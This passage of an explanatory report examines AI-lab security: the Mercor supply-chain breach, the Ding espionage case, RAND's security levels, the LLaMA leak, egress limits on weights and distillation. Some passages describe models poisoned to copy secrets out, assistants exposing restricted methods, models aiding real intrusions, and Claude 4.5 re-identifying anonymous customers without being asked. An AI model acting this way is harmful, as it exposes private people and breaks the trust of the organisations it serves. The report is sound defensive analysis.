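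The model will miss some people. If the files concern 50,000 people and it finds 97 per cent of them, 1,500 will not get a letter. Sending the files to an outside provider also gives another company a copy. An open-weight model avoids this, but someone has to set it up, preferably before the theft.

A model may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right customer in 77 per cent of these tests. When told to protect privacy, it did so in only 7 per cent, and it did slightly worse at the task. An investigator who leaves out that instruction may get a report that names the people the codes were meant to protect.

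Keeping less data is the surest way to limit the harm from a future theft, though it doesn't help with data already stolen. ENISA gives a telephone company's call records a context score of 3 if they cover a year and 2 if they cover a week. If ease of identification is at its maximum and the circumstances of the breach add 1, deleting the older records lowers the severity score from 4 to 3. But the company loses evidence it might need in a dispute and data its analysts might want, and tax or telecoms law may require it to keep some records. It also has to find and delete the copies in backups and at its suppliers.

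Organisations can also store names separately from codes and give the same person a different code in each table. A thief then can't use a single number to join all the tables, which is how FulcrumSec joined the records of the lender's customers. The organisation's own staff can't either, so it has to run a service that translates between the codes, and guard that service more closely than anything else.

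Separation does little to protect free text. Wen and Li tested several ways of cleaning 143 of their interviews. Software that masks names of people, places and organisations lowered the models' average success rate at identifying people only from 75 to 62 per cent, because ordinary phrases about a job or a project still identified the person. When a model trained on earlier attacks chose what to remove, the success rate fell to 35 per cent, although the team deleted less than 3 per cent of the text. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well, but a bank can't put false details in its customer notes and still use them. If a note records that a dentist in a small town asked for more time to pay after her husband died in March, a thief may need only the local newspaper's death notices to find her name.

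## The Mercor breach and research secrets in AI laboratories

AI laboratories also keep valuable knowledge in free text, such as research notes, chat messages and instructions to the people who write their training material. Some of this text is on suppliers' computers. Mercor, a company in San Francisco, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write and grade the examples that AI models learn from. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so one break-in at Mercor could expose several competitors' secrets.

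### The theft from a shared supplier

In late March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their software to AI models. The group used a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reported that Mercor was the first victim of TeamPCP's campaign to confirm a breach.

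Lapsus$, an extortion group, then claimed to have Mercor's data. The Record put the claim at hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan put it at up to four terabytes. Court filings and the hackers' own statements, relayed by The Next Web, break the larger figure into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. If that breakdown is right, nearly three quarters of the data was about the experts and would interest a fraudster more than a rival laboratory. The samples that Lapsus$ published also appeared to include internal chat messages.

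Mercor finished its investigation in June and said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information, and that it had no evidence of fraud (Mercor, 2026). One lawsuit against the company alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected. The two statements are compatible, since 40,000 is less than 1 per cent of five million. Mercor did not say how much data the thieves took.

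It also said the effect on customers was very limited, because many of them have the experts work on the customer's own platform. That is a good reason to expect that Mercor held fewer of their secrets. However, the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed data, and a screenshot taken during work on a customer's platform could show part of that platform. Carlini and colleagues had a model look through a million pictures for about $10,000, so a determined buyer could afford to search a large number of screenshots.

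Mercor's customers reacted to the breach in different ways. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta later said it had ended the work, Teiss reported in *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, and said its users' data was unaffected, Benzinga reported. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, which can be true only if Mercor was not counting Meta.

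The breach did not stop Mercor's growth. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70 per cent on a year earlier, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By July it was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Evidently, its customers either did not consider the loss a disaster or could not easily find the same experts elsewhere.

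### What outsiders inferred about training methods

The Next Web wrote that the breach may have revealed how laboratories select data, how they tell experts to label it and which training strategies they use. Commentators inferred from published descriptions of the leak that some developers have a model grade the experts' work before people review the doubtful cases, define a good answer by several yes-or-no criteria, and revise these criteria often. Some of this was already public, and a competitor would learn much less from knowing that such criteria exist than from reading them.

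Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, warns that outsiders do not know how much training data or process information leaked. He gives the reported asking price as $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, which is less than the more than $1.5 million Mercor pays its experts each day. The files may have been a bargain, but the sellers may also not have known what they had, or may have expected few developers to risk using data that Mercor's customers could recognise.

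### Two earlier thefts

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal forum in early 2023 where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest technology. The hacker took details from these discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

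The other case involved an employee. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, all for China's benefit (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). He took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said he uploaded them to a personal cloud account (Help Net Security, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*). The documents were mostly about Google's AI supercomputers, including their custom chips, networks and software, according to Stocktwits' *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For ‘Economic Espionage’ On Sharing AI Trade Secrets*. Ding told Chinese investors that he could build a world-class supercomputer (ITPro, *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*).

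Laboratories may expect such leaks to do little damage because they assume that the important message will be hard to find among so many others, that fragments are harmless on their own, that outsiders cannot follow internal shorthand, and that leaked research soon goes out of date. Cheap AI analysis affects each assumption differently.

### Volume and fragments

If 1,000 researchers each write 30 messages a day for 250 days a year, they produce 7.5 million messages, or about 375 million tokens at 50 tokens each. Reading them all would cost $37.50 with GPT-6 Luna and $3,750 with GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, not counting the cost of the models' answers. A laboratory can therefore no longer rely on the volume of its messages to hide anything a model can recognise.

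Recognising an important research idea is harder than recognising a password, because the model has to judge what is new and what would work elsewhere. Suppose 75 of the 7.5 million messages matter, and the model wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. An expert would then have to check about 7,500 false alarms, which at two minutes each and $200 an hour would take 250 hours and cost $50,000. That might deter a small gang, but it is a minor expense for a rival laboratory or a government.

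Neither of the earlier thieves had much sorting to do. OpenAI's staff had already gathered their technical discussions in one forum. Ding understood the material, and an engineer could read 2,000 pages in about 67 hours at two minutes a page. The two cases show that the volume of data gave little protection even before cheap AI analysis, as long as the thief found the right place or already worked at the company. Cheap analysis makes more difference to outsiders who get a mixed archive like Mercor's.

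Fragments of research can combine exactly, even when they share no name or customer number. Engineers use a rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a model that uses all its parameters for every token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Suppose an invoice shows that a laboratory used seven million processor-hours for a training run, and a settings file lists the model's size as 100 billion parameters. If each processor carries out 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the run took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Dividing by six times the number of parameters gives about 17 trillion training tokens, a number that appears in neither document. Any engineer with both documents could do this calculation, but an AI model helps because it can find them among millions of others and link them to the same run.

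A rival cannot tell from the sum which text the laboratory chose or why it stopped at 17 trillion tokens. Guessing the reasons from scattered hints is the kind of interpretation Heuer warned about, because the same hints fit several explanations. The rival could spend months copying a choice the laboratory made only because it ran out of time.

### Shorthand and age

Researchers write to colleagues who already know the background, so a message such as "Kestrel beats Juniper on short inputs but loses the long ones" means nothing to someone who intercepts it alone. But a thief who has the whole forum can use a model to collect every message that mentions Kestrel, usually including one in which somebody explained it to a new colleague. Codenames therefore protect a complete archive much less than they protect a few stray messages.

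That dictionary leaves out anything the staff only said aloud. If a message about a fix reads "done, as discussed", a model may invent a plausible fix, and an outsider would struggle to tell that it was wrong. A laboratory could test its own exposure by giving a model only a copy of its forum, asking it to explain the codenames, and having staff check the answers.

As for age, AI research moves quickly enough that some secrets lose their value within weeks. RAND's 2026 report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a developer whose methods are *t* months behind needs

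2<sup>*t*/8</sup>

times as much computing as the leader for the same result. A developer 24 months behind needs eight times as much. If it steals documents that are 16 months old and can use everything in them, it needs only four times as much, so stale documents have halved its costs. A developer only 12 months behind gains nothing from the same documents. How stale a leak is therefore depends on who reads it.

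As with stolen passwords, faster reading helps most with secrets that go out of date soonest, but it doesn't keep them useful for longer. Some knowledge lasts longer than the trend suggests. Records of failed experiments can save a rival from repeating them years later, and companies use chip and network designs for longer than they use a training trick. Much of what Ding took was this longer-lasting kind of knowledge.

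### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights include ways of training a model, improving it after its main training and running it more cheaply. The definition excludes raw data and model weights, so it leaves out much of what Mercor's experts produce, but it includes the methods for choosing and grading that material.

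A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a research insight is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and the researchers who apply it need to know it. An insight may also be very small, and the experts RAND consulted said that some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call. RAND gives the attention mechanism behind today's language models as an example, and finds no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

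Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen research insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The report illustrates this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have made each of their later models more useful.

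The report lists 44 ways to steal insights. Nine involve physical access to systems, and nine involve surveillance or unexpected access to data and networks. Seven work through people, five are specific to AI and four go through suppliers. The other ten are more familiar kinds of hacking, which involve running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, and undermining or bypassing access controls. The experts were most worried about the methods that work through people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, former employees and poisoned software. TeamPCP's attack reached Mercor through poisoned software.

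RAND's discussion of AI mainly covers leaks through a laboratory's own tools. A coding assistant that can read all the company's code may show a restricted method to someone not authorized to see it. An attacker might also poison a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less protected place. The first risk is directly relevant to the analysis bottleneck. If staff can question an assistant that searches every internal document, an intruder with one employee's account can ask it the same questions and doesn't need to copy the archive or pay to have it sorted.

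### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. Each level adds security measures to those of the level below it and of the matching level on RAND's separate scale for protecting model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main added measures | Effect on research |
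|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Keep internal test models off the public internet, monitor important devices for intrusions | Very small |
| ISL2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypt devices, share sensitive work only with teams that need it, follow set procedures when staff leave | Small |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Label documents, create formal compartments, ban personal devices and USB sticks, watch for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
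| ISL4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Disconnect sensitive networks, require two people for the most sensitive access, use copies that expire, restrict travel | Changes how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, years and up to $1 billion | Work only at isolated sites with cleared staff, let nobody work in two of the top compartments | Severe |

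The central idea is to divide research into compartments, which are groups of people and files that others in the company cannot reach, so that one stolen account or disloyal employee exposes only part of the research. At ISL2, employees do this informally by telling only those who need to know. At ISL3, the company names the compartments and enforces them with software, and at ISL4 it separates them with encryption. Compartments also limit what a thief can learn from cheap AI analysis, because a model can't connect fragments that the thief never obtained.

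Ding's case would fall under ISL3, which is meant to stop insiders. Blocking uploads to personal accounts and watching for unusual copying might have caught him during the roughly 11 months he was taking documents. Sharing research only within teams, as at ISL2, could have limited what the hacker found in OpenAI's forum, although a company-wide forum is meant to let people read about other teams' work. Mercor's case is different because a customer can meet every standard and still lose information held by its supplier. ISL3 includes auditing outside software and keeping it at a fixed version so that a poisoned update is not installed automatically. For this to help in a case like Mercor's, the laboratory would have to require its suppliers to do the same.

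The levels are expert judgements and have not yet been tested in practice. They draw on a workshop in May 2025 with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely and in their own time. Most were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so the report is probably a better guide to attacks than to how much the measures would slow research. The participants largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about the costly measures, such as shielded rooms. Those from intelligence work mostly considered these measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted them.

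### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting secrets first

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI when the hacker entered its forum. According to the New York Times, he later told the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. In 2024, after leaving the company, he argued publicly that laboratories need to protect algorithmic secrets years before they need the strongest protection for weights.

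His argument is mainly about timing. He thought stealing the weights of 2024 models would not help a rival state much, because those models would soon be out of date. He expected the weights of much more powerful models to matter enormously. Those models did not exist yet, but researchers were already working out how to make them. A laboratory that waited for the powerful model before tightening its security would already have lost the methods for making it.

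Aschenbrenner put the value of the secrets at that of a computing cluster ten or more times larger. This follows from his estimate that methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, if the victim is two years ahead:

10<sup>0.5 × 2</sup> = 10.

With a six-month lead, the same estimate gives a factor of only about 1.8. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how far ahead the victim is. He expected the leading American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets.

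He argued that AI laboratories could keep their research secret, because only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough and trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He also predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026. It isn't possible to tell from the public record whether this happened.

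### What a document does not convey

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A gang that stole a recipe but lacked these could still sell it to a laboratory that has them. Kannegieter uses the same point to argue that limiting rivals' access to advanced chips becomes more important if they can steal expert data.

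Engineers also know things they never write down, such as which warning signs to ignore during a long training run. This unwritten knowledge protects a complicated system with thousands of adjustable settings much better than it protects a simple idea. Language models probably weaken the protection further, since they can turn a written description into working code and help debug it. But testing at full scale is still expensive, and a rival that misunderstands one setting may discover the mistake only after spending millions of dollars on computing.

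Other laboratories may also find the same method on their own, in which case the theft only saves them the time they would have needed to find it. RAND points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with much less computing, partly because of its own algorithmic improvements. Knowledge also moves legally when people change jobs and suppliers take on new customers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and to seek Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Those clients could benefit from what Mercor has learnt about the work without receiving another customer's secrets.

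These limits matter when a laboratory decides how much speed to give up for security. Aschenbrenner argued that a country is better off doing research at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping its lead than working at full speed and having everything stolen. Suppose a laboratory is 12 months ahead and security slows it by 10 per cent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a leak would erase the whole lead, security is worth the delay when it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by more than 10 percentage points. If stolen documents would erase only half the lead, security has to lower that chance by more than 20 points. Aschenbrenner and those who doubt him disagree largely about how likely a leak is and how much of the lead it would erase.

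Secrecy also does harm that this sum leaves out. Compartments keep researchers from noticing that another team has already solved their problem or made a dangerous mistake. They also make it harder for outside researchers, journalists and regulators to check what a laboratory says about its models. RAND's ISL2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but ISL4 adds company reviews of what employees publish and say to the media. A company could use such reviews to hide embarrassing facts as well as technical secrets.

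### Labels and deletion

A laboratory can't put every message behind the strictest controls, so it has to decide which ones need them. Asset-sensitivity labels record that decision on the file or message. At ISL3 the computer enforces the labels, for example by blocking attempts to copy a restricted file to an unapproved place.

Labels let a thief look for the files marked "restricted" and skip the rest. This was a serious drawback when the thief would otherwise have had to read everything, but a model can now do the first sort of a year's messages for about $40, so labels save the thief very little. The company still gets their full benefit, and it can use a small model to suggest labels at the same low price. It should label whole collections as well as single documents, because the invoice and the settings file in the earlier example would each look harmless on their own.

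A retention limit requires a company to delete material after a fixed time. If the 1,000 researchers keep their messages for three years, an intruder can copy 22.5 million of them. If the company deletes messages after 90 days, about 1.9 million remain, or 8 per cent. The deleted messages include many of the early explanations that would have let a model decode the shorthand. The limit helps less against an intruder who stays for a year and copies messages as they appear, and it does not protect copies that suppliers keep. It also leaves the newest messages exposed, which are often the most valuable.

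Deletion removes some of the laboratory's records of its own work, including records of failed experiments that new staff would otherwise know not to repeat. The laboratory could keep a short, carefully guarded record of results and delete the surrounding discussion, but investigators sometimes need that discussion. The public learnt of the intrusion into OpenAI's forum more than a year after it happened. Under a 90-day retention limit, the messages the hacker read would have been deleted by then unless someone had preserved them.

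## Model weights, which need no reading

People who steal a laboratory's messages still have to work out what they mean, but people who steal model weights can use them as soon as the model runs, even if they don't know how the laboratory trained it. The difficulty of analyzing stolen data was therefore never the main protection for weights, and cheap AI analysis does little to make them less secure.

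The weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training, according to a RAND report (2024). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its parts. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

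### What it takes to run a stolen model

A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. To run at a useful speed, it must fit in the fast memory of graphics processors. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them can hold the weights and has 128 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $17,500 a month. The $190,000 that one victim agreed to pay The Gentlemen would cover almost 11 months of rent.

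A thief who wanted to compete with the developer, or to do research with many copies of the model, would need far more hardware. Ten thousand such servers would cost about $175 million a month, and the thief would have to find someone willing to rent out 80,000 processors. A shortage of hardware therefore limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model, but does little to prevent use on a smaller scale.

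The thief also needs software that can run the model. The weights are large tables of numbers, and the software has to combine them in the order set by the model's architecture. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The architecture is also harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small amount of information and many engineers need to know it. Free software already runs many open-weight designs, so a stolen model that resembles one of them needs little new programming. An unusual design, or one that depends on the developer's own chips, would take longer.

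### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Anyone can download open-weight models for free, so a model's weights are worth stealing only if it is better than those. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in December 2026, using benchmark scores, that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. If a thief steals one of those closed models and needs a month to get it running, the stolen model will be ahead of the free alternatives for about two months. During that time the developer will keep improving its own models, but the stolen copy will improve only if the thief trains it further.

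Two months is long enough to do damage. The criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 attacked 17 organisations in about one month. A thief might also steal a model that the developer has not released, which would be further ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because it feared devastating cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers doubted how much difference such models made, because smaller, cheaper and openly available ones might already do much of what Mythos could. If they were right, stealing Mythos would have added less to the danger because much of that danger already existed.

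Open-weight models can also be further behind in a particular skill than the average gap of three months. For example, unreleased models have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, but someone with the weights could use the model to look for the same weaknesses again, without waiting for open-weight models to catch up.

### The LLaMA leak

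The best-known leak of weights happened in 2023. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights of all four models. Many outsiders already had a copy, so the leak didn't require breaking into Meta.

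Other people put the weights to use within days. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which could run the smallest model on a laptop. It stored each parameter in about half a byte instead of two bytes, which cut the model to around four gigabytes. Researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 training the same model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They called the result Alpaca, and hobbyists soon made their own versions.

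Meta asked websites to take down the copies but could not recall those that people had already downloaded. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to the company about the leak and warned of fraud, spam and malware. In July Meta released Llama 2, a better family of models that most companies could use for free. Less than five months after the leak, people had little reason to look for the leaked weights.

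The best-documented results of the LLaMA leak are software and research projects, partly because anyone who used the model for fraud had reason to hide it. The leak shows how quickly people can use weights without analysing them. But it is a poor guide to how hard a frontier model of 2026 would be to run, because the smallest LLaMA fitted on a laptop and Meta had published the software to run it.

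RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In the less certain case, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models. Mistral had built that model on Llama 2, so existing free software could run it. Both leaks came from people who had received a copy from the developer, directly or through a customer. FulcrumSec's claimed taking of 33 models from Novo Nordisk would, if true, be a case of theft by hackers, but Novo Nordisk has not confirmed it.

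### Documents that help plan a theft

Cheap analysis probably helps thieves most before they steal the weights. A laboratory's messages and technical documents can show which systems hold the weights, who approves access to them and what the security staff monitor. This is another case of the mosaic effect, since most of the messages look harmless individually. A model can collect them much faster than a person can.

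Outsiders can sometimes reach such messages. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that testers had exploited flaws in other companies' products to get into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service its staff use. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both do most of their work on Slack. But reading staff conversations does not give an intruder the weights. The hacker who entered OpenAI's forum in 2023 never reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

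The best evidence that analysis helps an intruder comes from ordinary victims. In the Mexican case, a model analysed the tax authority's servers and suggested where the hacker could go next. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks needed no such analysis, so it is still a guess that it would help against a well-guarded laboratory. The guess is reasonable because the analysis is mostly searching and linking, which models do well. Open-weight models can do it too, so the laboratory can't rely on a provider to notice the misuse. Measures from RAND's insight security levels, such as dividing research into compartments, therefore help protect weights as well as ideas.

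The laboratory can use AI analysis too. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) set a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of attackers or disloyal staff. The company has an advantage because it can search everything, while an intruder usually sees only part. But these central records are also the ones an intruder would most like to copy, so the company would have to guard them almost as carefully as the weights.

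### Getting an unfamiliar model to run

A thief who already has the weights could ask an AI model to write the missing software. The task suits AI well because it is easy to test. The stolen model writes sensible sentences if the program combines the tables correctly, and usually writes nonsense if it doesn't. An AI agent can keep revising the program until the output makes sense.

The evidence for this is indirect, because both leaked models ran on software that already existed. The programming help would also matter least to the most likely thieves, since a state that can steal weights from a leading laboratory can also find engineers to run them. A small gang would gain more, but it would first have to steal the weights, which is much harder. It could also get the help from an open-weight model or an ordinary commercial one, since getting a model to run looks like a normal engineering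 job.

### What the weights reveal about training

A model memorises some of its training text, so someone who has the weights can try to extract it. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could extract gigabytes of training data from open-weight models. If a thief did the same with a stolen model, cheap AI analysis would again be useful for finding names, passwords or a customer's private documents in the extracted text.

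However, the weights cannot hold most of the training data word for word. A training run on 17 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, uses about 68 terabytes of text, while the weights take up one terabyte. Much of the text also comes from public websites, and a rival would most want the private part, such as the examples that Mercor's experts write. The researchers also extracted training text from ChatGPT by using it, so a thief may not need the weights to get such text.

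The weights are even less informative about training methods. They are the result of training and contain no record of which experiments failed or why the laboratory chose one set of data over another. The laboratory's documents are a better source for that. Researchers can already study open-weight models trained with similar methods, but this has not made the leading laboratories' training choices obvious.

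### A stolen model as an analyst

Thieves could also use a stolen model to read other stolen data, with no provider to monitor them. Open-weight models already allow this and are better for simple sorting. If the eight-processor server described above processes 10,000 tokens a second, it would take about 19 hours and cost roughly $470 to read the start of all 700,000 files in the earlier archive. A small commercial model could do this for about $105, and a small open-weight model can run on a single graphics card.

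A stronger model is more useful for inferences across many documents. In 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could reliably work out the Enron trader's affair. But if open-weight models are three months behind, a thief can usually wait, because a medical diagnosis or a list of someone's relatives will still be valuable then. The stolen model helps only with secrets that lose their value sooner, such as a planned merger, and only if the thief gets it running in time.

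Criminals' choices also suggest that they have little need to steal model weights. The affiliates whose servers SOCRadar found used commercial models through OpenRouter, and other criminals used stolen API keys. Both methods give them the latest models without having to steal and run them. A state that wants to analyse secret material has more reason to avoid an American provider, but it can use open-weight models instead. Stealing weights makes much more sense for someone who wants the model's rarest abilities, such as finding flaws that no open-weight model can find, or a head start in building their own models.

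### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines a security level (SL) for each of five classes of attacker. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. A developer at SL4 can stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking services, and one at SL5 can stop their top-priority operations. RAND later based its insight security levels on the same classes of attacker.

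To develop the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked for frontier AI companies. It listed the known kinds of attack and asked experts to judge which attackers could carry out each one. RAND included an attack only if it found a real example, most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely, or several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The scores are rough averages of opinions that sometimes differed widely, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The levels are therefore more useful for comparing a company's defences with a standard than for predicting whether a particular theft will succeed.

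### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at that level can keep out criminals but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

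Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not verify the report. Anthropic's objection is serious because outsiders cannot see many of the relevant controls. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists ten of them, including a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights. A reviewer who can't check how well such a rule works could rate the company too low or too high.

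The company's documents nevertheless support the main finding. The February report says the company's protections are designed to stop attackers who do not work for a state and unsophisticated insiders. They do not cover states that use new kinds of attack, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. SL3 includes insiders, so this gap alone might explain a rating just below that level. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next report said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop such state attackers. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic fully meets SL3, and nobody claims that it meets SL4.

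Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic itself names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. Reaching that level would be expensive. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's comments that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories should "frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would at least keep a careful company from falling behind a careless one in the same country.

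In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce its productivity, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. In its roadmap, it aims to complete most of a long list of other security improvements by July 2027. It also says there that AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the models most worth stealing may arrive before the protection is ready.

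The laboratories are also hiring people who know how states spy. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. Such staff should help a laboratory recognise a state operation, but they cannot replace controls that slow research and that the company has not yet accepted.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of weights gives their owner a defence that documents do not have. At 100 megabits a second, a terabyte takes

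8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. A data centre's connections are much faster, and at 10 gigabits a second the same transfer takes only 13 minutes. A developer can slow it down by limiting how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. The table shows the effect of a limit of one megabit a second. The messages are those of the imaginary laboratory with 1,000 researchers.

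| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research idea on one page | 3 kilobytes | less than a thousandth of a second | 0.02 seconds |
| A year of the laboratory's messages | 1.5 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| The four LLaMA models | 235 gigabytes | 5.2 hours | 22 days |
| A trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |

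The limit gives security staff three months to notice the theft of the large model, but the page would be gone before anyone could react. An engineer can also memorise the page and walk out. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the time needed to steal the weights, and a small model would take much less time, so the limit protects the largest models best.

A model's answers are small, so a developer can set the limit for each server not far above what those answers need. A server that writes 5,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 20 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 19 months. Thousands of servers together send much more, so the developer also has to monitor the total. Models that produce images or video need a higher limit.

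Anthropic puts such limits first in its list of ten controls. It says they make the theft of several terabytes slower and easier to detect, but does not claim that they prevent it. The delay helps only if someone is watching for theft. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying away a disk, which is one reason Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals in October. The company also has to move weights between data centres, so it needs exceptions to the limits and strict rules about who can approve them.

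Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outgoing answers came from a particular set of weights. This could make the limits more effective, because if a developer let out only answers that passed the check, even a small amount of other data would stand out.

RAND points out that most uses of model weights do not require anyone to read them in full, so a developer can let staff use a model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Ideas are harder to protect this way because people have to read them.

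### Distillation

Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. They can do this by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Alpaca, an early example, learnt to follow instructions from text that an OpenAI model had written. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller ones. Anthropic defines a distillation attack as the systematic and unauthorised collection of a model's answers to train another model, by people who get around controls such as regional restrictions (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

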